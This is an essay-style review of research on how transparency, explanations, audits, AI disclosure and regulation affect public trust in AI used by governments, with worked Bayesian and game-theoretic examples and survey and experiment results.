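In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can undermine good work because experts often act on reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If the public demands reasons it can follow, experts may invent some or restrict themselves to actions that are easy to defend. For example, an experienced fraud investigator might recognise forged rent receipts without being able to explain how. If she had to justify every investigation publicly, she might claim to have followed a simple rule, or she might stop pursuing forgeries. A software company under the same pressure might drop variables that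 predict fraud well but sound odd when explained to the public.

Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he treats it as a trade-off. An investigator's unexplained hunch may be skill or prejudice, and outsiders can't tell which without testing her results. His argument is strongest for research and professional judgement, and weaker when the state takes away someone's income, because that person needs a reason they can contest, even if providing one makes the decision somewhat less accurate. It also applies less to an audit by fellow specialists, who can follow technical reasons that the public can't.

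### Who decides that a system is trustworthy

Laux and colleagues criticise the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission wanted trustworthy AI, but in practice the proposal treated a system as trustworthy if its remaining risks were "acceptable". For most high-risk systems, the developer would make that judgement. The Act as adopted still requires providers to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

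Laux and colleagues object that acceptability is a moral question. A statistician can estimate how many honest people the score will send to investigators, but has no special authority to decide how many are too many. In 43 research papers, Mehrotra and colleagues similarly found trustworthiness to be a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. Laux and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness comes from a continuing process of controls, communication and accountability, so nobody can settle it with a label before the sale. If the label persuades people anyway, they may trust a system more than it deserves.

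The label might not persuade people. In risk research, trust in regulators correlates with acceptance of a technology's risks, but it is uncertain which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, people must trust the AI Act before it can make AI acceptable to them. Laux and colleagues screened 541 papers on trust and public-sector AI and found only nine empirical papers that matched their question, none with participants from the EU.

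*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* suggests in reply that certification and the CE mark, the European sign of conformity, serve as proxies for trustworthiness. Some people check the system and others rely on the result, as buyers of electrical goods already do. *Beyond trustworthy AI* adds that the adopted Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, which would weaken the criticism that it promises something it can't deliver. But these proxies are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and the company checks the fraud score itself.

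### Trusting the people who check

Knowles and Richards start from the same division of labour but go further, arguing that the public can't relate to thousands of separate AI systems but can trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules, auditors and penalties. They take their framework from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. An institution needs shared meanings, so that everyone knows what evidence shows a system to be fair. It also needs norms, reinforced by punishing those who break them, and people with the power to punish, who must themselves face checks.

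Most people never study an institution, so they judge its quality by how its representatives behave. Knowles and Richards call this behavior facework. A regulator builds trust by announcing that it has found and withdrawn a harmful system, and a company does so by pointing to a rigorous outside audit. Hiding failures, or letting every company certify itself, undermines trust.

More surprisingly, they class explaining a model's inner workings to the general public as harmful facework, because it implies that ordinary people must judge each system for themselves when the institution should have done so for them. Documentation remains essential, but it is meant for auditors. Over time, the auditors' decisions would form a body of precedents, much like case law, about which systems are acceptable. Members of the public could still challenge a system, and their lawsuits would add to the precedents.

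Knowles and Richards offer this as a theory and did not measure trust. Their claim about explanations seems to contradict procedural justice theory, but much of the conflict disappears if the two apply to different people. For example, a cleaner whose payments were stopped needs to know why the benefits office stopped them, while a neighbour who has never applied for benefits doesn't. Their advice to publicise failures is also risky. News of a withdrawn system might show residents that the regulator is active, or it might be the first they hear of AI going wrong.

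Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that standards and audits cannot create trust on their own. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships, they treat trust as a moral relationship that developers and communities build over years of working together. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system that meets every standard. If the authorities have singled out one neighbourhood for investigation for decades, its residents have little reason to trust a system because those same authorities accept its certificate. An audit could still be part of the remedy, for example if the residents helped choose what the auditors test. Knowles and Richards (2024), in *ACM Techbrief*, write that trustworthiness produces trust only when people perceive it from their own perspectives.

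In another paper, Knowles suggests that people distrust AI because they fear it will wrongly classify them as untrustworthy, and that this fear is well founded. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 10,000 applicants are cheating, and a model flags 180 of them along with 5 per cent of the 9,800 honest applicants. Of the 670 people flagged, 490 would be honest, or nearly three in four. An auditor could confirm every figure and find the model working as designed, but publishing the result would spread a justified fear. The remedy would be to accuse fewer honest people. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls for means of correcting errors in proportion to the risk of making them, and doubts whether openness builds trust in AI as it does in other institutions.

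### Publication, audit and the value of a pass

These arguments support giving the applicant the facts and reasons in her case, and sending the model, data and logs to an auditor. The public mainly needs information about the audit, including who paid for it, what standard the auditor applied, how many systems failed and what happened to them.

The number of failures may look like a detail for specialists, but a pass means little without it. Suppose a resident thinks a system is 70 per cent likely to be sound. An auditor then passes it, and she knows that the audit passes 95 per cent of sound systems and 40 per cent of unsound ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, yields:

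P(sound | pass) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.785 ≈ 0.85

Her confidence should rise from 70 to about 85 per cent. A laxer audit also passes 95 per cent of sound systems, but it lets through 90 per cent of unsound ones:

P(sound | pass) = 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.935 ≈ 0.71

This pass adds about one percentage point. The same calculation applies to a reassuring explanation that an unfair system could produce as easily as a fair one.

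If she can't tell which audit took place and considers both equally likely, she should be about 77 per cent confident after a pass. That is too low for a company that chose the stricter audit and too high for one that chose the lax audit, so companies have a reason to look for lenient auditors. Laux and colleagues feared this under the 2021 proposal, because providers could choose and pay the outside assessors, who would want repeat business.

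People also begin with different beliefs about the system. A resident who gives it a 20 per cent chance of being sound should raise that to about 37 per cent after the stricter audit, and would still be right to think it is probably unsound.

If the system fails the stricter audit, the first resident's confidence should fall to about 16 per cent. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 785 would pass and 215 would fail, and her average confidence across all of them would still be 70 per cent. So if her expectations were accurate, auditing can't raise her trust on average. It only moves trust from the bad systems to the good ones, which is what O'Neill asked for. Average trust should rise if people had been too pessimistic, or if the prospect of an audit makes companies improve their systems. If that prospect raised the share of sound systems from 70 to 90 per cent, a pass from the stricter audit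 would justify about 96 per cent confidence.

### Games between users, developers and regulators

Whether companies improve depends on what everyone else does, and game theorists have tried to model this. In their models, users, developers and regulators each follow a simple strategy and tend to copy others who do better.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust in a developer as checking on it less often. In its main example, a developer earns 4 points for each round in which someone uses its system. Making the system safe takes 0.5 points a round, and the fine for an unsafe system is 0.1 points a round. If the user never checks, a safe developer therefore keeps 3.5 points a round and an unsafe one keeps 3.9. A user who does check leaves the unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, which cuts that developer's average to 0.39 points a round.

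On these numbers, developers do better by building safe systems as long as just over 11 per cent of users check and the rest adopt without checking. But checking takes effort, so once most developers are safe, each user is tempted to skip it and rely on others. When too few people check, unsafe systems return. In one set of simulations, developers built safe systems when checking took little effort. When the effort was set at 0.5, development swung repeatedly between safe and unsafe. When it was set at 1, developers became unsafe and users gave up on the technology.

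The populations can settle into one of three lasting states: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The third state is stable when the fine exceeds the cost of safety, even if users never check, but a population is more likely to reach it if users are vigilant. If unsafe AI does people more harm than good, the first state is also stable, however large the fine. Developers earn nothing by being safe when nobody will try their products, so distrust can continue after the conditions that caused it have ended.

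Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make AI easy to check, through transparency and accessible audits, and impose serious penalties. Under their definition of trust, though, easier checking helps because it keeps some people from trusting blindly. This supports openness as a way to make AI safer and more widely used, but only indirectly as a way to increase trust.

In their model, the fine is automatic. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines why a regulator would impose it. Its regulators receive funding when people adopt AI, and can either pay for proper enforcement or cut corners. If users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, cutting corners always leaves regulators better off, however severe the punishment for developers. Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps a little but can create a cycle in which enforcement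 makes developers comply, regulators stop looking because there is nobody left to catch, and unsafe development resumes.

A better outcome becomes possible when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding, worth 4 points in the example. If enforcement costs 0.5 points, the regulator does better by enforcing, and trust, enforcement and safe development can all persist. If it costs 5, conditional trust isn't enough, and it can even keep people from using systems that would have benefited them. This is close to a mathematical version of Knowles and Richards's theory, but it requires that users can see whether the regulator does its job.

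Both results depend on strong assumptions. The models assume that every check gives the right answer, although real companies can rig explanations and select test cases. They also assume that the regulator's reputation is public, accurate and free to consult. Most importantly, they assume that users can refuse to use the system, which the cleaner can't do. At the benefits office, only the city could take the user's role, by refusing to buy the software, perhaps under pressure from voters. Neither paper tests its model against real behaviour, so the numbers illustrate how the incentives work but aren't forecasts.

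### Predictions that observation could test

The theories differ enough for evidence to separate them.

| Idea | What observers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | People who lose accept the decision more readily if they get reasons and a hearing | Reasons please only those who win |
| Accountability | Companies fix faults before an audit or disclosure date, even if few people read the results | Systems stay the same until someone is fined |
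| Well-placed trust | Disclosure raises trust in sound systems and lowers it in unsound ones | Disclosure raises trust in both equally |
| Seeing without power | Published records lead to corrections mainly where skilled readers can force a change | Corrections follow publication regardless of who reads it |
| Distorted expertise | Officials who must give public reasons favour decisions that are easy to defend | Their decisions stay the same or become more accurate |
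| Institutional trust | News of audits and penalties raises trust among people who never read a document | Penalties lower trust in all AI |
| Fear of false accusation | Cutting wrongful flags raises trust more than explaining them does | Trust doesn't change with the error rate |
| Games of checking | Unsafe systems spread when checking becomes harder, even if fines stay the same | Fines alone predict how safe systems are |

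Procedural justice theory and Knowles and Richards come closest to contradicting each other on the effect of a letter explaining a score. A fair test would vary both the letters and the news about the regulator, and would measure trust separately in applicants and in residents who have never applied. Researchers will probably find it easier to recruit volunteers and ask them to imagine being refused, but those volunteers belong to neither group.

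## What controlled experiments show about explanation, disclosure and trust

Experiments on trust in AI decisions have a large advantage over ordinary surveys, even though most only ask volunteers to imagine being refused something. Researchers randomly choose who gets an explanation, so if the people who get one trust the decision more, the explanation is probably the reason.

The results depend heavily on what researchers tell people. Explaining a particular decision usually raises trust, though apparently not by much, and in a trial with real investors, explanations didn't make people more likely to accept the recommendation. In Belgium, general promises about ethical AI did very little to raise trust. When someone admits to using AI, others tend to trust that person less. People may keep following an AI assistant that is always wrong unless someone tells them which answers were wrong.

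### Reasons for a particular decision

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) separated access to an algorithm from an explanation of its result. At a benefits office, access would mean publishing the model, while an explanation would be a letter mentioning the claimant's three changes of address. One scenario was a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and the other was suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

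The explanation increased trust more than access did, and it increased trust in the human official as well as the algorithm. This fits procedural justice theory, since giving reasons helped even though both scenarios involved bad news. But the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios, and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone isn't enough to foster trust.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again raised trust, but this time so did access, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists the outcome as "mixed" in its atlas of replications. That seems fair for the experiment as a whole, but the effect of explanations now has support from a second, very different country. It's less clear why the results for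 access differed. Chinese participants may value it more, or one of the two results may be a fluke.

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues built a mock version of a recommender system that the Dutch police use, rather than relying on a written scenario, and tested it on representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. In the smaller experiment, participants could get an explanation of the procedure, the rationale for the recommendation, or both. Each of these options raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The larger experiment tested instructions for getting the result the person wanted, which resemble the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice suggested.

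Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This would help an office with little money for research into explanations, but it would be bad for calibrated trust because a letter with the wrong reasons could work as well as one with the right reasons. The experiments can't rule this out because they varied the kind of explanation but not its truth. Technical tests have also shown that fluent explanations often leave out what influenced a model.

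More information doesn't automatically mean more trust. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) asked people recruited online to judge an automated system for approving loans. Some saw only part of the available explanation, while others also saw details such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the outcome. The amount of information affected whether people felt adequately informed, and those who did also rated the system as more trustworthy. However, random assignment supports a causal claim only for the first finding. The second is a correlation, and trusting people may be easier to satisfy.

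Boulu-Reshef and Louafi's *Explaining Algorithms* (2026) is the best guide to the size of the effect across a whole population. The study used nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy, and each person judged six systems in areas such as finance, health and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide, but worries about privacy persisted. The increase came mostly from people viewing the systems more favourably, and less from changes in what they believed about them. I find that slightly worrying, because an explanation ought to work mainly by informing people.

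The same two researchers also took part in a trial with real money. For *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (2026), Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi worked with a leading French robo-adviser, a company whose software recommends investments. Its website showed randomly chosen clients graphs explaining their risk score and recommended portfolio, and showed others the usual page. Clients who saw the graphs were no more likely to accept the recommendation and didn't use the platform more.

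This result doesn't show that the explanations failed to raise trust, because someone can find a graph reassuring and still prefer safer investments. Some clients may also have understood their score better and found good reason to reject it. Acceptance seemed to depend more on circumstances. First-time users accepted the recommendation more often than returning users, and phone users more often than desktop users. The researchers didn't assign devices, however, so the device itself may not be the cause.

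I would give this trial more weight than any single imagined scenario as evidence of what people do after reading an explanation. It is weaker evidence about public offices, because the clients had chosen the company and could take their money elsewhere, while the cleaner can't go elsewhere for her benefits.

### Promises, certificates and labels

Most residents are more likely to come across a statement that the government's AI is lawful, ethical and supervised than to get a letter about a score. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tested such statements in two survey experiments in Belgium, with 891 and 597 people.

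All the participants first read about three federal AI projects. One looked for potholes, another picked out tax returns that were likely to be fraudulent, and another followed crowds at events through their mobile phones. The text added that independent experts had questions about privacy, and that it isn't always clear why a program reaches a decision. Some participants then read one or more assurances:

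- In the larger experiment, these were that independent data lawyers would supervise the projects, that decisions would always be completely explainable, and that the government would restrict itself to its own data or to anonymous data from businesses.
- In the smaller experiment, these were that trained civil servants would review every result, that projects with a high risk of discrimination would get extra checks, and that a tamper-proof record would show who had tried to open the data.

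These promises cover much of what the European guidelines ask for, including explainability, traceability and human oversight, but they made almost no difference to trust. There was weak evidence that the assurances about discrimination and data security helped slightly, but it didn't hold up. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy consistently trusted the projects less, and those who already trusted the government were more willing to share their data. One respondent wrote that they had lost benefits because a computer had swapped a date between them and their mother, an experience that a written assurance about data lawyers seems unlikely to outweigh.

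The experiments could have missed a small effect. If the larger one divided its participants evenly between no assurance, a legal assurance, and a legal and ethical assurance, each group had about 297 people. Researchers measure such effects in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. With two groups of 297, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.23 standard deviations:

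2.8 × √(2/297) ≈ 0.23

By convention a difference of 0.2 counts as small, so a modest benefit remains possible. A large one is unlikely.

The result for the data lawyers need not contradict Knowles and Richards's theory that independent supervision should reassure the public. The theory is about seeing an institution act, for example when a regulator withdraws a harmful system, but the Belgian participants read only what the government intended to do. A careless government could make the same promises as a careful one, so a sensible reader has little reason to change their mind because of them.

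Before the experiments, Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed officials and campaign groups. The officials hoped to earn trust through safeguards in each project, while the campaigners judged new projects by what they knew of earlier failures elsewhere. Kleizen and colleagues concluded that guidelines may be most useful for preventing such failures over the long term, and that governments shouldn't expect guidelines to raise trust quickly.

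Few experiments have tested audit certificates and labels, even though governments have proposed them since at least 2018. In a 2023 survey of 302 people, Scharowski and colleagues found that a certification label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. This is encouraging for supporters of labels, but a more useful experiment would compare a strict certificate with a lax one to see whether people notice the difference. Researchers could also tell some participants that several products had failed the audit.

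### Admitting to the use of AI

An explanation gives people reasons for a result. Disclosure tells them only that somebody used AI, and it affects trust quite differently.

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in people and organisations, including supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. In each experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less.

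Trust still fell when the person softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It also fell, though by less, among people with favourable views of technology. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure reduces trust because it makes the work seem less legitimate, meaning less in keeping with what people consider proper for that job.

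These experiments measure trust in the person or firm that used AI, not in the AI itself. A student might believe that software marks essays more accurately than the professor does, and still think less of a professor who lets it do the marking. So the experiments don't show that transparency about AI systems makes people distrust those systems.

They may still matter to the benefits office. If it writes, "A computer program scored your application", the cleaner could feel that an official owed her personal attention, and trust the office less. A legal duty to disclose might not prevent that reaction, because trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Organisations could face the same problem when they comply with Article 50 of the AI Act by telling people they're chatting with a machine. However, people may be more likely to expect a computer to process a benefit claim than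 to grade an essay.

Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. This supports the claim that secrecy costs trust, but only if the secret comes out. Say that disclosure costs a firm 18 per cent of its clients' trust and exposure would cost it 36 per cent (I made up the second figure). The expected losses are equal when the chance of exposure is:

18 / 36 = 0.5

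Unless exposure is likely enough, a firm that cares only about trust does better to say nothing about its use of AI. Inspections could make disclosure the better choice by raising the chance of exposure, but the firm would then disclose only to limit its loss of trust. Ober notes that the loss from disclosure may shrink as AI becomes more widespread and better understood. If it does, earlier disclosers will have suffered a loss of trust that later ones avoid.

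### How far one failure spreads

Governments worry that a scandal over one AI system will turn people against others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 American studies with 3,724 people in total. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, and the text blamed either an algorithm or a person but was otherwise the same. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), whether another algorithm, or another person, would make similar mistakes elsewhere.

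| Mistake that participants read about | Participants | Average rating, algorithm | Average rating, person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to disability care in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Wrong welfare payments in Britain | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 people in computing and high tech | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
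| Wrong unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Wrong family benefits in Michigan | 201 parents and expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When *d* is 0.35, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. People generalise more from an algorithm's mistake, but most of these effects are modest.

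Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to people's belief that algorithms are more alike than humans are. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 on a 7-point scale, and that of humans at 4.46. But different agencies often buy their systems from different companies, so a fault in one system may reveal little about another. Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised as much as those who did badly.

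Two short pieces of information did help. When participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the rating for a second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a second person. In another study, the rating was 4.30 when the second algorithm only assisted a human who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm that decided alone.

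The result for human oversight is good news for a government trying to limit the damage from a scandal, but participants had no information about whether the human would catch any mistakes. Laux and colleagues had worried that people would be reassured by oversight without knowing whether it works.

Some ethicists fear that officials will follow algorithms because the public would punish them for wrongly overruling one. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested for this in two experiments about judges, using three representative American samples. They found no support for the expected pattern of blame, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. So public blame may not discourage officials from using their own judgement, but a manager who counts skipped investigations still could.

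Longoni and colleagues also asked parents how likely they would be to apply for family benefits. One group read about an algorithm's mistakes and then considered applying to a state that used an algorithm. The other read about a person's mistakes and considered applying to a state that used a person. The first group was less inclined to apply, averaging 3.97 compared with 2.93 on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply". Such reluctance could leave a family without money it is entitled to because of a fault in another state's software. But participants only imagined needing the benefit, and someone with rent due might apply anyway.

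The largest effect concerned trust in an agency. After reading about a failure to monitor and prevent child abuse, 200 participants rated how much they would trust a police department in another state that used either an algorithm or a person for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person (*d* = 1.13). I doubt that the failure caused all of this gap, because every participant had read about one. Many people would probably prefer a person to protect children from abuse even if no algorithm had ever failed at it. This objection is weaker for the ratings of future mistakes, because adding a sentence about different contractors removed that gap.

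None of these studies tested whether secrecy made things worse. In the Arkansas story, a disabled woman's home care dropped from 56 to 32 hours a week without explanation, whether the cut was attributed to an algorithm or a person.

*What Are You Hiding?* (2018) varied the transparency of the E-meter, a program that judges whether someone's account of an experience is positive or negative. More transparency limited the damage when the program's verdict clashed with users' expectations, but made users think the program less accurate when the verdict matched them. Perhaps users who were content with the answer noticed flaws in how the program had reached it.

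If this result carries over to public services, openness would protect trust in an office somewhat when things go wrong but reduce it slightly when they go right. That is a reasonable trade-off for a government that expects occasional failures. But judging the mood of a diary entry is very different from stopping someone's income, and the experiment measured perceived accuracy, which is only part of trust.

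### Trust that doesn't follow accuracy

Experiments on explanations mostly measure whether explanations increase trust. A better test of calibrated trust is whether people trust accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in 2024 that the mere prospect of an explanation can make people feel they understand how an algorithm works when they don't. If so, a legal right to an explanation might make many people more confident in the fraud score even if they never use that right and learn nothing new about the score.

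*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people could learn from experience. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first experiment, with 123 American students, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade the student in the fifth.

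When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistants that had always been right. Those assistants persuaded people 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for assistants that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, a perfect record gave assistants no persuasive advantage. Those that had always been right persuaded people 38 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, so the difference is probably due to chance.

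The researchers had chosen hard questions. In a trial run, students got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing, so they were unlikely to catch a mistake on their own. The finding therefore applies more to a caseworker looking at a score of 81, who might learn only months later whether a flagged applicant had cheated, than to an applicant who sees that the office has her address wrong.

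Participants also tended to rely on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only after they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that people distrust AI by default. Too much trust was the more urgent problem, at least for quiz questions in a friendly chat.

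A published audit could supply some of the missing feedback by showing caseworkers and residents how often the fraud score is wrong. But the students found out within minutes that they personally had been misled, which is much more vivid than an error rate in a report. I don't know of an experiment that tests whether published figures change people's trust as sharply.

Explanations can lower trust for good reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it applied a different standard of fairness from their own. Researchers who count only increases in trust as success would classify this result as a failure, though O'Neill would probably consider it a success.

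### From a short scenario to lasting trust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), covers 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, while nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, and 28.3 per cent concerned the United States. Broad claims about the public therefore rest on a fairly small body of experiments, and we may not learn much from them about countries where people have had very different experiences of the state.

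A larger difficulty is that a typical survey experiment records what people think a few minutes after reading a paragraph, while residents form their view of a benefits office over years, from letters, news stories and relatives' experiences. The first reaction to an explanation may wear off within a week, or it could grow if the office explains itself well every time and people come to expect it. An experiment that uses a short scenario can't show which of these happens.

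Participants are also paid to pay attention. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale among people who read it. If one recipient in five reads it properly, average trust among recipients rises by 2 points. If one resident in 50 gets such a letter, average trust in the whole city rises by:

10 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 0.04 points

Press coverage and word of mouth could spread the effect further, but they could also spread complaints. Even a strong experimental result therefore doesn't imply that a duty to explain will visibly change public opinion.

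The experiments are still useful, though more for comparing messages than for predicting how much trust a law will produce, because many of their artificial features apply equally to every group. If explaining a decision works better than giving access to the code in a made-up visa case, a real immigration office has a decent reason to improve its letters before it publishes its code. The Belgian results are also a warning. If a promise doesn't impress people who have just read it, it probably won't impress people who barely glance at it on a website.

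A city could learn more by experimenting on its own letters. It couldn't fairly deny some applicants reasons that the law entitles them to, but it could introduce a fuller letter one district at a time, in random order, and compare districts that have it with districts still waiting. It should ask both applicants and their neighbours about trust after a week and again after a year. It should also count how many mistakes applicants correct, because a letter that helps an applicant get her payments back would be worth sending even if she never trusts the office again.

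## What surveys show about the public's demands and its trust

In surveys, large majorities favour nearly every AI safeguard that pollsters suggest. It's much less clear that these safeguards would raise trust, because people's confidence in AI rules seems to depend heavily on what they already think of the authorities behind them. People also use AI far more than they did in 2022, even though trust in it has fallen in many countries, which casts doubt on the idea that distrust holds back adoption.

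### How many people trust AI

The broadest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It asked each person about one of four subjects, assigned at random: AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. It measured trust mainly by how willing people were to rely on a system's output and share information with it, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' idea of accepting vulnerability.

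Overall, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither. The study's headline figure of 54 per cent "wary" combines the last two groups. Trust was highest for healthcare, at 52 per cent, and lowest for hiring and promotion, at 42 per cent. Of the four subjects, hiring is the most like a benefits office's fraud score. More people thought well of AI's technical ability (65 per cent) than of its safety and ethics (52 per cent). Yet 72 per cent accepted its use at least moderately, so at least a quarter accepted AI without being willing to trust it.

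Trust ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria and was generally higher in emerging economies. Some of the high figures should be treated with caution. In India, 87 per cent of respondents had a university degree, and 92 per cent used AI at least every few months. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed Indian adults face to face in early 2025, it found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but no adjustment can show how people who never go online would have answered.

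### The safeguards people ask for

Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether people would be "more willing to trust" an AI system under eight conditions.

| Condition | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organisation trains its staff in responsible use | 84% |
| A human can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
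| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party has assured it | 74% |

The average is about 83 per cent, which is also the study's figure for assurance as a whole. Even for third-party assurance, 74 per cent of people agreed while only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI, so at least 28 per cent agreed without being willing to trust it. But "more willing" could mean a move from completely unwilling to mostly unwilling, and the figures include people who only somewhat agreed.

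None of the eight conditions is an explanation of a decision or the publication of a model or its data, so the table offers little evidence about transparency in the narrow sense. It does cover the external audit, which came last, possibly because "an independent third party" could be anyone, while people can imagine using a right to opt out. Knowles and Richards might add that people need to see auditors at work before an audit can reassure them.

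KPMG sells assurance, including for AI systems, and helped pay for a study that advises organisations to invest in assurance. The university team ran the research independently, and third-party assurance came last in the results, which is unlikely if the study was designed to favour KPMG. KPMG's interest is more a reason to be careful with the advice than to doubt the percentages.

The polling company Ipsos asked more directly about openness in its 2025 survey of 30 countries. According to its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 79 per cent agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and 40 per cent agreed strongly. In New Zealand, Ipsos (2026) put the figure at 85 per cent. Public demand for disclosure doesn't mean that disclosure will increase trust. In experiments, people trusted those who admitted using AI less than those who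 didn't. The two findings are compatible, since people may want disclosure so that they know when to refuse something made with AI.

Europeans also want controls on AI. Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports on a survey by the research firm Verian for Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys, in which 84 per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management, primarily to protect privacy and ensure transparency. It's hard to know how much of that agreement concerns transparency, because people could have agreed for the sake of privacy alone. In the same survey, 62 per cent viewed AI at work favourably, so many of those who want controls aren't hostile to the technology. Gillespie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of public support for regulation, along with a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan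 Turing Institute.

### Why belief in safeguards goes with trust

The most influential result of the Melbourne study is probably its statistical model, which predicts how much a person trusts AI from their other answers. In simplified form, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average:

predicted trust = 0.62 × institutions + 0.23 × benefits + 0.11 × literacy − 0.08 × risks

"Institutions" combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health services to use AI in the public interest. "Benefits" and "risks" are what people expect or fear from AI, and "literacy" covers their knowledge, skills and training. The model predicts that someone one standard deviation above average on institutions, and average on the rest, will be 0.62 standard deviations above average on trust. The equivalent figure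 for literacy is only 0.11. Together, the predictors account for 79 per cent of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for a survey of attitudes.

A government cannot assume from these findings that passing better safeguards will raise trust. Gillespie and colleagues call these factors "drivers" of trust, but they warn in their appendix that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", since everyone answered all the questions at one time. People who already trust AI may assume that somebody has made it safe. A generally trusting person may also give favourable answers about AI, the law and Google.

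Some of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions. One of the four questions about safeguards asks whether there are enough "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is nearly a question about trust.

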